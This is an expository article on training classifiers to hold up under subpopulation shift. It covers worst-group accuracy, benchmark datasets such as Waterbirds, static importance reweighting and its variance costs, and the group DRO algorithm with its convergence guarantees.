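# Static reweighting, adversarial reweighting and group DRO for subpopulation shift

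## Subpopulation shift and worst-group accuracy

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of the groups in a population between a model's training data and the data it is used on. The groups and the examples within each group stay the same. A classifier with excellent average accuracy can fail badly under such a change. The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to illustrate the problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They trained ResNet50, a common image network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It classified nearly every training image in every group correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

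Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset by cutting birds from photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land, so the four combinations of bird type and background form groups of very unequal size.

| | Land background | Water background |
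|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Some later papers attach these counts to the wrong groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) both list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. They appear to swap both the bird labels and the background labels. The makers of the dataset give waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images. If those 56 are 5% of the waterbirds, there are about 1,100 waterbirds in total, so the 1,057 must be the waterbirds on water.

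A high average can hide the problem because some groups are so small. A rule that classified images by background alone would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%, but would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. The network clearly learned more than that rule, since its worst-group accuracy is 60% rather than zero, yet the two averages differ by only about two points. A 40% error rate in a group with 1.2% of the data lowers the average by only about half a percentage point.

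Kirichenko and colleagues varied the correlation between bird and background and kept the rest of the training setup fixed. Standard training reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy when backgrounds were split evenly, 73.8% when the usual 95% matched the bird, and 38.4% when all of them matched, which left no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water to learn from. The correlation therefore seems to cause the drop. Recent work still reports a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) lists standard training on Waterbirds at 90.7% on average and 64.9% on the worst group.

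### Mixtures of groups

Each example has a class label y, which the model must predict, and an attribute a, which is some other property, such as the background of a picture or the gender of the person in it. An attribute is spurious if it is correlated with the class in the training data but may not be when the model is used. A group is usually one combination of class and attribute, g = (y, a), so two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups.

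Standard training is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example has the same weight in this average, so a group's total weight is proportional to its size.

Now let P_g be the distribution of examples within group g. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training and test distributions as two mixtures of the same ingredients:

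P_train = Σ_g α_g P_g  and  P_test = Σ_g β_g P_g

The proportions α_g sum to one, and so do the β_g, which are not known in advance. For Waterbirds, α_g is 73.0% for landbirds on land and 1.2% for waterbirds on land.

Write R_g(θ) for the model's expected loss on group g. Moving from training to test proportions changes the expected loss by

Σ_g (β_g − α_g) R_g(θ)

If the model has the same loss on every group, this sum is zero and changing the group proportions cannot hurt the model. Otherwise, as *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) explains, the effect depends on how far the proportions move, how much the group losses differ, and whether the shift is towards groups with high or low loss. A shift towards groups with low loss can make the model look better.

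Since β is unknown, a cautious designer might ask for the model whose loss is lowest under the worst possible β. There are infinitely many mixtures, but the search among them is short. For a fixed model, the loss under proportions q is Σ_g q_g R_g(θ), a weighted average of the group losses, and an average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. It equals that number when all the weight sits on the group with the highest loss. With two groups at losses of 0.1 and 0.9, for instance, a fifty-fifty mixture has loss 0.5, and every further step towards the harder group raises it until that group is all there is. Hence

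max over all mixtures q of Σ_g q_g R_g(θ) = max_g R_g(θ)

and protecting a model against every possible remixing comes down to lowering its loss on its single worst group. Sagawa and colleagues put the same point in the language of linear programming, where the optimum always lies at a corner of the feasible set.

The argument works for error rates too, because an error rate is also an average. This is why the standard measure in this field is worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the accuracies computed separately for each group. Sampling error aside, no remixing of the groups could produce a lower accuracy. The network with 60.0% accuracy on its worst group would score at most 80% on a population drawn half from that group, and only if it made no mistakes on the other half.

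### What the definition leaves out

All of this assumes that the P_g stay fixed. Older statistical models of shift make different assumptions. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. Under label shift, the class proportions change, but the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) treats subpopulation shift as a separate case because both assumptions can fail. Both fail on Waterbirds if the backgrounds become evenly split within each class. The waterbird class goes from nearly all water scenes to half land scenes, which violates the label shift assumption. The covariate shift assumption fails because an unrecognizable bird over water is a waterbird 85% of the time in the training set but only 23% of the time after the shift, which is the overall share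 of waterbirds.

The mix of examples within a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most of the existing methods it compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species in the minority group of Waterbirds changed. In a similar test with face photographs, one of these methods, PDE, fell by about 34.7%. The comparison is not neutral, because the paper proposes its own method for such cases, which held up better. Still, a good score on the original groups evidently gives little protection when the makeup of a group changes.

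Worst-group accuracy is hard to estimate because the worst group tends to be small. The Waterbirds test set has 5,794 images. With the training set's group proportions, it would contain about 68 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% on 68 images has a standard error of about six percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, then weighted the group results by training proportions when they reported average accuracy. They could balance the sets only because they made the images themselves. They warn that tuning a model for worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier with the skewed validation data that most practitioners have.

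A model can have high worst-group accuracy even when many of its alarms are false. Suppose a screening model tests 10,000 healthy people and 100 ill ones and classifies 90% of each group correctly. Its worst-group accuracy is 90%, but it flags 1,000 healthy people and 90 ill ones, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is only about 8%. Across the models that Yang and colleagues trained, higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-case precision, and they single out medical diagnosis as an area where this is a concern.

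### The four standard datasets

Most comparisons of weighting methods use Waterbirds and three larger datasets. The training counts below come from Sagawa and colleagues, except those for CivilComments, which come from Yang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
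| CelebA | Blond hair or not, in celebrity photographs | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comment or not | Mention of any of eight demographic identities | 148,304 | 1,003 comments |

Idrissi and colleagues found that 24.2% of the women in CelebA are blond, but only 2.0% of the men. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM reached 94.8% average accuracy on CelebA and 41.1% on its worst group. This gap is wider than the one on Waterbirds, even though CelebA's smallest group has about 25 times as many examples, so a group's absolute size evidently doesn't predict the gap on its own.

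The attribute in MultiNLI is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". Crowdworkers often used these words when they had to contradict a sentence, so 76.1% of the pairs with one of them are contradictions, against 30.0% of the pairs without. Three classes and two attribute values make six groups. ERM got 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

CivilComments fits the definitions less neatly because its groups overlap, as *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that defined the task, acknowledges. A comment can mention several of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The score is the lowest accuracy across 16 groups, which are the toxic and non-toxic comments for each identity. To train group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues instead use coarser groups, based on toxicity and whether a comment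 mentions any of the eight identities. The smallest of these, toxic comments that mention no identity, has 12,731 examples.

### Four kinds of shift

An unequal set of groups can come about in several ways, and Yang and colleagues separate four. They treat an input x as made up of core features x_core, which really do indicate the class (the bird), and attributes a (the background). Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a class into three factors:

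P(y | x) = P(x_core | y) / P(x_core) × P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core) × P(y)

The core factor is the evidence that should determine the prediction, and by assumption it does not change between training and use. The attribute factor measures how much more common the attribute is in this class than in general, and the class factor P(y) is how common the class is. Skewed training data distort the attribute factor, the class factor or both.

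Waterbirds shows how strong the distortion can be. Land backgrounds appear in 5.0% of waterbird images and 74.1% of all images, which gives an attribute factor of 0.068. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the data, so the chance that a training image with a land background shows a waterbird is 0.068 × 23.2%, or 1.6%. The chance that a training image with a water background shows a landbird is 14.8%. The attribute factor and the small share of waterbirds both count against a waterbird on land. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found the highest test error in that group when they trained large models with extra weight on the small groups.

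The four kinds of shift are these:

- **Spurious correlation.** An attribute goes with a class in training and not in use. In MetaShift, a collection of cat and dog pictures, the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors.
- **Attribute imbalance.** Some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, whatever the class. Only about 7% of the MultiNLI training pairs contain a negation word.
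- **Class imbalance.** Some classes are much rarer than others. In MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict from clinical notes whether a hospital patient will die, one outcome accounts for about nine patients in ten.
- **Attribute generalization.** Some attribute values never occur in training, or never with a given class. In NICO++, a set of pictures of 60 kinds of object in six settings such as grass, rock and water, Yang and colleagues removed the rarest pairings of object and setting from the training data and kept them for validation and testing.

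Real datasets mix these types of shift. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance, CelebA as having spurious correlation and class imbalance, and CivilComments as having attribute and class imbalance. The strength of the association between class and attribute also varies widely. Normalized mutual information, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA, 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments. Waterbirds is an extreme case, so a method that does well on it may not do as well where the association is weaker.

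Attribute generalization is difficult for any weighting method because a weight multiplies the loss on training examples, and a group with α_g = 0 has none. When a group does have examples, a method can give them more weight than their number alone would. The main approaches differ in how the weights are set and what information is used. In static reweighting, the practitioner fixes the weights before training and needs only the size of each group or class. In group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the algorithm updates the weights during training using the current loss of each labelled group. In adversarial reweighting, an adversary sets the weights to raise the model's loss, using only the examples and the model's performance on them, without group labels.

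## Static reweighting, with weights fixed before training

Static reweighting is a use of importance weighting, a statistical method for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. Take a fixed model whose loss on an example with input x and class y is ℓ(x, y). The training examples come from a density p_train, but the designer wants the average loss under another density, p_test. Give each example the weight

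w(x, y) = p_test(x, y) / p_train(x, y)

The expected weighted loss on training data is then

E_train[w ℓ] = ∫ (p_test / p_train) · ℓ · p_train = ∫ ℓ · p_test = E_test[ℓ]

because p_train cancels. The average weighted loss over a training sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the test loss, as long as p_train is above zero wherever p_test is. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace this way of training models to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000, which dealt with covariate shift, where the ratio depends on the input alone.

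Estimating the ratio is often the hard part. Kimura and Hino describe several methods and warn that their accuracy drops sharply when the two distributions are far apart. This problem does not arise under subpopulation shift. An example from group g has density α_g P_g in training and β_g P_g in use, so P_g also cancels and the weight is β_g / α_g. Computing the weights only requires counting the examples in each group and choosing the target proportions, without modeling the distribution of bird photographs.

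The usual choice is to make all G groups equally common, with β_g = 1/G. If n_g of the n training examples are in group g, the inverse-frequency weight for that group is n / (G n_g). The table gives these weights for Waterbirds, next to the weights that balance only the two classes.

| Group | Images | Group weight | Share of total weight | Class weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
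| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 25% | 0.65 | 47.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 25% | 2.15 | 47.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 | 25% | 0.65 | 2.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 | 25% | 2.15 | 2.5% |

The group weights raise the training error of the rule that classifies images by background alone from 5% to 50%, no better than a coin toss.

### Weighting, resampling and subsampling

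A practitioner can multiply the losses by the weights, change how often training draws each example, or discard examples. The terms for these methods vary across papers. For instance, Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" to mean changing the sampling rates.

Neural networks learn from batches, small sets of examples that each produce one update of the parameters. If a batch has 32 images and the weights apply only to the losses, about 69% of Waterbirds batches contain no waterbird on land. When a batch does include one, that image counts nearly as much as the other 31 together, so the updates are uneven.

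Resampling draws images with probabilities proportional to their weights, which puts eight images from each group in the average batch. The expected update is the same as with weighted losses, but it varies less from batch to batch. The drawback is repetition. In 4,795 draws, the equivalent of one pass through the data, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while about 71% of the landbirds on land never appear. The best resampled Waterbirds models of Idrissi and colleagues stopped after about three passes, by which point roughly 64% of the landbirds on land would have appeared at least once. They point out that resampling with an early stop resembles subsampling in this respect.

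Subsampling keeps 56 images from each group, 224 in total, and discards the rest, including 98% of the landbirds on land. A pass through the data is therefore faster, taking a median of 5 minutes in the same experiments, compared with 33 for group resampling. Subsampling also changes which examples the network can fit, which matters because the effect of weights can fade in a large network that trains until it fits every example. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first.

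### Balancing by class

Group weights require an attribute label for every training example. Class weights, n / (2n_y) for two classes with n_y of the n training examples in class y, need only class labels, but they correct the class imbalance and not the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, they raise waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% of the total training weight, but 95% of the birds in each class still appear on their usual background.

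How much class weighting can help depends on the dataset. In CelebA, only 15% of the people are blond, so class weights multiply the influence of blond men by 3.4. In MultiNLI, the three classes are almost the same size, so every class weight is within 0.3% of one, while group weights range from 0.5 to 22.6. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, class resampling raised worst-group accuracy only slightly over ERM on MultiNLI (from 67.6% to 68.0%) and more on CelebA (from 79.7% to 82.9%). Model selection still relied on attribute labels in the validation data.

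Subsampling by class did worse than ERM on average, and ten points worse on CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that randomly discarding most of a large class may also discard most of a small group within it. On Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds to 1,113 would leave about 56 of the 184 shown on water.

### What uneven weights cost

An unbiased estimate can still be a noisy one. Suppose the losses are independent and have a common variance s². A plain average of m losses has variance s²/m, while the weighted average Σwℓ / Σw has variance s² Σw² / (Σw)². The two are equal when

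m = (Σw)² / Σw²

and this m is the effective sample size: the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. For Waterbirds with group weights, Σw is 4,795 and Σw² is about 35,241, so the effective sample size is about 652, or 14% of the images. Subsampling leaves 224. The common variance is a generous assumption, since the error indicator varies more in a group with 40% errors than in one with 2%.

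With equal target shares for four groups, the formula reduces to 16 / Σ(1/n_g), and the smallest group dominates the sum. Doubling the number of landbirds on land would raise the effective sample size only from 652 to 656, while adding 56 waterbirds on land would raise it to 1,026. With only the original 56 waterbirds on land, it could not exceed 16 × 56 = 896, even with unlimited images of the other three groups. The weights also magnify labelling errors, since one mislabelled waterbird on land has as much influence as 62 landbirds on land.

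Kimura and Hino report that full importance weighting has proved unstable in numerical experiments, and that Shimodaira proposed flattening the weights by raising the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives ERM, and λ = 1 gives full weighting. With λ = 1/2 on Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land would have 6.6% of the total weight, compared with 25% under full weighting, and the effective sample size would be about 3,176. Another version caps the weights by dividing p_test by a blend of p_train and p_test. Both versions introduce some bias in exchange for stability, and both require tuning λ.

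### The best weights for a finite sample

How far should the weights move back towards ERM? Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, work out the answer exactly enough to be useful in a simple case. Two groups share the same linear relation between d features and an outcome, except that the intercept is a_1 in group 1 and a_0 in group 0. Group 1 makes up a fraction p_tr of the n training examples and p_te of the test population. Training gives it a fraction p of the total weight, so p = p_tr is ERM and p = p_te is importance weighting. For large n, the expected squared test error is approximately the noise variance σ² plus two terms:

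bias: [(p − p_te)² + p_te(1 − p_te)] (a_1 − a_0)²

variance: σ² [p²/p_tr + (1 − p)²/(1 − p_tr)] (d + 1)/n

The bias is smallest at p_te and the variance at p_tr. In fact the variance term is σ²(d + 1) divided by the effective sample size. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

p* = (p_te + η p_tr) / (1 + η), with η = σ²(d + 1) / [n (a_1 − a_0)² p_tr(1 − p_tr)]

The best p lies between the two mixtures. It is closer to the training mixture when there are many features, few examples, a small minority or little difference between the groups.

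For example, let group 1 be 10% of the training data and 50% of the test population, with 50 features, unit noise and intercepts that differ by one. With 1,000 examples, the best p is about 0.36. The error above the noise would be about 0.46 for ERM, 0.39 for importance weighting and 0.36 at the best p, so importance weighting is much better than ERM but not optimal. With 10,000 examples, the best p rises to 0.48 and importance weighting performs almost as well as the best p.

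A neural network has no such formula, so Holstege and colleagues search for the weights with a two-level optimization. They set aside part of the data for validation and start from weights based on the ratio of test to training proportions. The inner level fits the model with the current weights. The outer level computes how a small change in each group's weight would alter the fitted model and therefore the validation loss, in which every example carries its full importance weight. The procedure adjusts the weights to lower this loss, refits the model and repeats, finally keeping the weights with the lowest validation loss. Waterbirds has only four such weights, which limits overfitting, but the procedure is not guaranteed to find the best ones.

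Their experiments covered five existing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In each of the 15 cases, they refitted only the last layer of a trained network and compared the method's standard weights with optimized ones over five runs. The optimized weights improved their target measure in 12 cases at the 10% significance level and in 8 at the 5% level. Only five gains exceeded 1%, and the largest was 5.61%. On CelebA, optimizing the weights did not improve a method that infers the hard examples from a first model's errors.

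The 10% level is lenient for 15 one-sided tests, but chance alone would produce only one or two false positives, and twelve tests were significant. Holstege and colleagues also tuned the other hyperparameters for the standard weights, which if anything put the new method at a disadvantage. The gains fit the theory too. They were larger on Waterbirds, the smallest dataset, and on CelebA they peaked with only about 10% of the data. They shrank at 5%, probably because the validation set had become too small for choosing weights. Whether the gains carry over to training a whole network is an open question, since each outer-level step would require refitting the network.

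Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, a preprint, reach the same kind of compromise by a different route. They bound the expected test loss for any convex, smooth loss with a strongly convex regularizer, a condition that logistic regression can meet and deep networks do not. The share of weight that minimizes the bound is

λ* = (1 − γ) × target share + γ × training share

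where γ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the minority gets smaller or the groups get more alike. If both groups have the same best predictor, γ is 1 and ERM is the right choice, because reweighting would add variance and remove no bias. The constants in γ are unknown in practice, so they pick it by cross-validation from the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

The measured benefits are modest. In simulated data with a 10% minority and a 50% target, the log loss was 0.542 with shrunken weights, 0.551 with ERM and 0.556 with full weights, while the standard deviation over 20 random seeds was around 0.04. The starkest test used Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, with women as 1% of the training data and 50% of the target:

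| Training examples | ERM | Full weights | Shrunken weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| 500 | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

Full weighting did worse than unweighted training (ERM) at every sample size. With 500 examples there are five women, each with a weight of 50, and the effective sample size is about 20. Shrinking the weights removed this loss but hardly improved on ERM. These numbers warrant some caution, because in another experiment Asiaee and Aryan list ERM at 74.8% on Adult with 1,000 examples and a 5% minority. The imbalance there is milder, so it is hard to see why accuracy would be so much lower.

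### How balanced the data should be

Weights change how much existing examples count in training. A designer who can still collect data can also choose how many examples to gather from each group. *Representation Matters* (2021) describes early experiments that varied both a group's number of examples and the total, then fitted curves that predict the group's error from the two numbers. A group can thus benefit from other groups' examples as well as its own, and the best allocation may be uneven.

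In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built variants of Waterbirds with 343 different sets of group proportions, trained a network on each and measured its average accuracy over the four groups. The balanced set scored 95.3%. The top tenth of the sets, many of them far from balanced, scored between 95.9% and 96.6%.

That is a small lead, and part of it may be luck, since the best of 343 single runs tends to benefit from noise. When Pan and colleagues repeated the highlighted sets with three random seeds, the scores ranged from 95.4% to 96.5%. In their theoretical model, where each group's features follow a bell curve, the balanced mixture scores 92.1% and the threshold for the top tenth is 91.8%. Both results suggest that scores are nearly flat across a broad range of mixtures, including the balanced one. The scores are averages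 over groups, so a mixture that scores well may not be the best one for the worst group.

A plateau is still useful when minority examples are expensive, because the nearest good mixture may be closer to the current one than perfect balance is. Pan and colleagues use their model to compute which change in proportions should raise average accuracy fastest. They tested three skewed starting mixtures on each of four datasets. After 15 steps, moving in this direction gave higher worst-group accuracy than moving towards balance in all 12 cases, by 2 to 7.5 points on Waterbirds. They chose starting mixtures where the model predicted a substantial gap, so the results do not represent a typical dataset.

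The same idea applies to resampling. One variant of 9,000 images had groups of 1,124, 28, 6,404 and 1,444. Oversampling to full balance repeated each of the 28 images about 229 times and gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, slightly below the 37.6% without resampling. An uneven target that raised the group of 28 to only 857 gave a worst-group accuracy of 54.1%. The matching comparison for subsampling is unusable because the entry for balanced subsampling lists an average over groups of 77.7% and a worst group of 83.7%, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member.

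Some datasets are hardly sensitive to group proportions. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) presents evidence that this sensitivity depends on how separate the groups are in the model's internal representation. This is consistent with the finite-sample formulas, in which reweighting helps little if the groups are alike. But estimates of separation are unreliable for small groups, and the paper cautions against using low sensitivity as an excuse not to collect data on marginalized people.

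### Groups, targets and counts

Static group weights depend on correct group labels, and mislabeling a small fraction of a large group can seriously distort a small one. If an annotator mislabels 1% of the landbirds on land (35 images) as landbirds on water, those images will make up 16% of the smaller group and receive more than ten times their correct weight.

The weights also depend on the target proportions. Sometimes these are known, as in the cases Asiaee and Aryan have in mind, where a census or a policy supplies them. But the equal shares in most benchmarks are a convention. In the regression example above, a wrong guess for p_te adds the squared mistake times (a_1 − a_0)² to the error. If the intercepts differ by one, aiming at 50% adds 0.04 when the true share is 30% and 0.16 when it is 10%.

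Reweighting cannot help a group that has no training examples, and a model can learn little from a handful, as the five women in the Adult test show.

Even with correct labels, a correct target and plenty of data, inverse-frequency weights control only the average of the group losses. A model with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 on four groups has the same weighted loss as a model with 0.3 on each, but its worst-group loss is three times as high. The weights depend on group size, and a group can be hard for reasons unrelated to its size.

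## Group DRO, with weights that follow the worst group

Group DRO bases a group's weight on its current loss instead of its size. Let L_g(θ) be the average training loss on group g, and let q be a list of m group weights, none of them negative, that sum to one. Training solves

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

The inner maximum equals the worst group's loss, so the solution is the model with the lowest worst-group loss.

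The objective is older than the Waterbirds experiments. Sagawa and colleagues credit it to Hu and colleagues, who applied it to label shift in 2018, and to Oren and colleagues, who used it in 2019 for generative models trained on data from several sources. Also in 2019, Mohri and colleagues analyzed it for federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, share one model and each client's data may follow a different distribution. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this case as its motivating example, with each client as a group.

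One way to train is to find the worst group at every step and update the model on that group alone. The algorithm of Oren and colleagues worked roughly like this. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, so they instead keep a weight for every group and change the weights gradually.

### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group g, with the same probability for every group, and then an example from that group.
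2. Compute the example's loss ℓ and multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a small step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move θ a small step in the direction that lowers ℓ, scaled by the new q_g.

In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use batches of examples and add momentum to the model's updates. The time for a pass through the data differs from ERM's by less than 5%. If η_q is zero, the weights q never change and the procedure is the same as resampling to equal group sizes, so group DRO differs from static reweighting in that it updates q during training.

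To see how q changes, suppose four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2, the step size η_q is 0.1, and each step uses the full data, so all four weights update at once.

| Group | Loss | Weight at the start | After 1 step | After 50 steps, losses unchanged | After 50 steps, third loss falling to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.241 | 0.004 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.018 | 0.256 |
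| 3 | 1.2 | 0.250 | 0.269 | 0.972 | 0.593 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.007 | 0.094 |

After one step, the third group's weight is only about 12% larger than the first group's, although its loss is 12 times as large. The effect compounds over further steps because the ratio of two groups' weights equals exp(η_q × the difference between their accumulated losses). If the losses stay unchanged, the third group has 97% of the weight after 50 steps.

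Losses normally change because the model trains on the weighted data. As the third group gains weight, each update does more to lower its loss, and the lower loss slows the growth of its weight. In the last column, the third group's loss is assumed to fall by 0.04 per step to 0.4 and then stay there, while the other losses remain fixed. The third group then ends with 59% of the weight. In a real run, the other groups' losses might also rise as the model trains less on them, which would shift some weight back to them.

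The third group still has more than twice the weight of the second at the end, although their losses have been equal for 30 steps. The weights reflect the whole history of training, so the ratio of the third group's weight to the second's falls only when the third group's loss drops below the second's. The weights settle once all groups that still have weight share the same loss and the others have lower losses. An easy group can thus end up with almost no weight, even if the group is small.

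### How fast the algorithm converges

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on how far the model can be from the best possible worst-group loss. They assume that θ stays within a distance B_Θ of the origin, that no loss exceeds B_ℓ and that no gradient is longer than B_∇. If one averages the parameters over all T steps, the expected excess in worst-group loss is at most

2m √(10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T)

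The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent, but grows with the number of groups m, so getting within ε of the optimum can take on the order of m² log m / ε² steps.

The factor m arises because the algorithm observes the loss of only one group per step and picks each group once every m steps on average. To get an unbiased estimate of all the group losses, the proof multiplies the observed loss by m and records zero for the other groups. These estimates are very noisy, and the noise increases with m.

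Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, reduce the dependence on m by treating training as a game in which one player chooses θ to lower the loss and the other chooses q to raise it. The second player faces a bandit problem, because it sees the loss only of the group it draws. One of their algorithms adapts EXP3, a bandit method. It draws group g with probability q_g instead of 1/m, takes an ordinary gradient step on θ, and multiplies q_g by exp(η_q ℓ / q_g). Groups with high weight now influence the model by being drawn more often, and the division by q_g compensates for how rarely low-weight groups are drawn.

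The bound for this algorithm is √2 · √(G²D² + 2M² m log m) / √T, where G limits the gradients, M limits the losses, and D is the largest distance between two allowed values of θ. The number of groups is now under the square root. The table shows how many steps each bound requires for an expected error of at most 0.1 when B_Θ, B_∇, B_ℓ, G and M are all 1, so D = 2.

| Groups | Bound of Sagawa and colleagues | Bound of Soma and colleagues |
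|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 153,000 steps | about 3,000 steps |
| 64 | about 84.5 million steps | about 107,000 steps |

Part of the gap comes from looser constants in the older proof. Both results are also upper bounds, so actual training may need far fewer steps. The scaling still matters for anyone who wants many narrow groups, because going from 4 groups to 64 multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by about 550 under the older bound and by about 36 under the newer one.

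A second algorithm by Soma and colleagues removes the factor log m, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on its rate by more than a constant factor. According to Zhang and colleagues, though, the convergence analysis has a subtle dependency problem, because the player choosing θ reacts to the earlier choices of q. They use a bandit method designed for opponents who react and prove that about m log m / ε² examples are enough with high probability. Drawing one example from every group at each step requires the same order of examples in total.

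Research on collaborative learning and multi-distribution learning addresses the same question, since it also seeks a single model that does well on several distributions. In 2022, Haghtalab and colleagues tried to reduce the number of examples needed by reusing samples, but Zhang and colleagues find a dependency problem in that analysis too. They credit Carmon and Hausler with a sound proof of the m log m / ε² result from the same year, although it holds only on average over the algorithm's random draws.

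These results assume an unlimited supply of new examples from every group, which rare groups seldom have. Zhang and colleagues also study the case where each group g has a fixed number of examples, n_g. Their method for this case takes more examples per step from larger groups and rescales the group losses, so that the error can shrink faster for large groups than for small ones. If the smallest group has n_min examples, the error for group g is of the order of (1/n_min + 1/√n_g) log m. Up to the log factor, this matches learning from group g alone as long as n_g is at most n_min². In Waterbirds, the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land, so n_min² is 3,136 and only the group of 3,498 landbirds on land exceeds it.

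These guarantees don't cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for a simple non-convex model, a single neuron that takes a weighted sum of d inputs and applies a function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Under conditions on the inputs, about d/ε² examples per group are enough to learn a neuron whose squared error, under the group weights that are hardest for the best neuron, is at most a constant times the best neuron's worst-group error, plus ε. This holds even if some labels are arbitrarily wrong. No efficient algorithm can bring the constant down to one in this setting, even with a single group. For larger networks the evidence is empirical. Sagawa and colleagues report that their algorithm behaves well in the networks they trained.

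### Adjusting for small groups

Group DRO sets its weights from training loss, but a small group can have a low training loss and still do badly on test data. Sagawa and colleagues saw this in a Waterbirds model that they trained using group DRO with a strong penalty on large parameters. The method needs this form of regularization in networks that can fit all their training data. In that model, the smallest group's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group.

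They correct for the expected difference by adding a term that depends on the group's size n_g:

min over θ of max over g of [L_g(θ) + C/√n_g]

The constant C is a hyperparameter. The form 1/√n_g is a heuristic borrowed from general bounds on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The added term does not depend on θ, so it affects the gradients only through the group weights. In ERM, it would add the same constant to every model's average loss and have no effect on training.

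With C = 2, which gave the best worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. If the two groups end up with equal adjusted losses, the smaller group's training loss is 0.23 lower. With C = 4, the adjustment was too large, and the small groups improved while the large ones got worse.

| Dataset | Worst group, unadjusted | Worst group, adjusted | Average, unadjusted | Average, adjusted |
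|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.6% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 86.7% | 87.8% | 93.5% | 93.4% |

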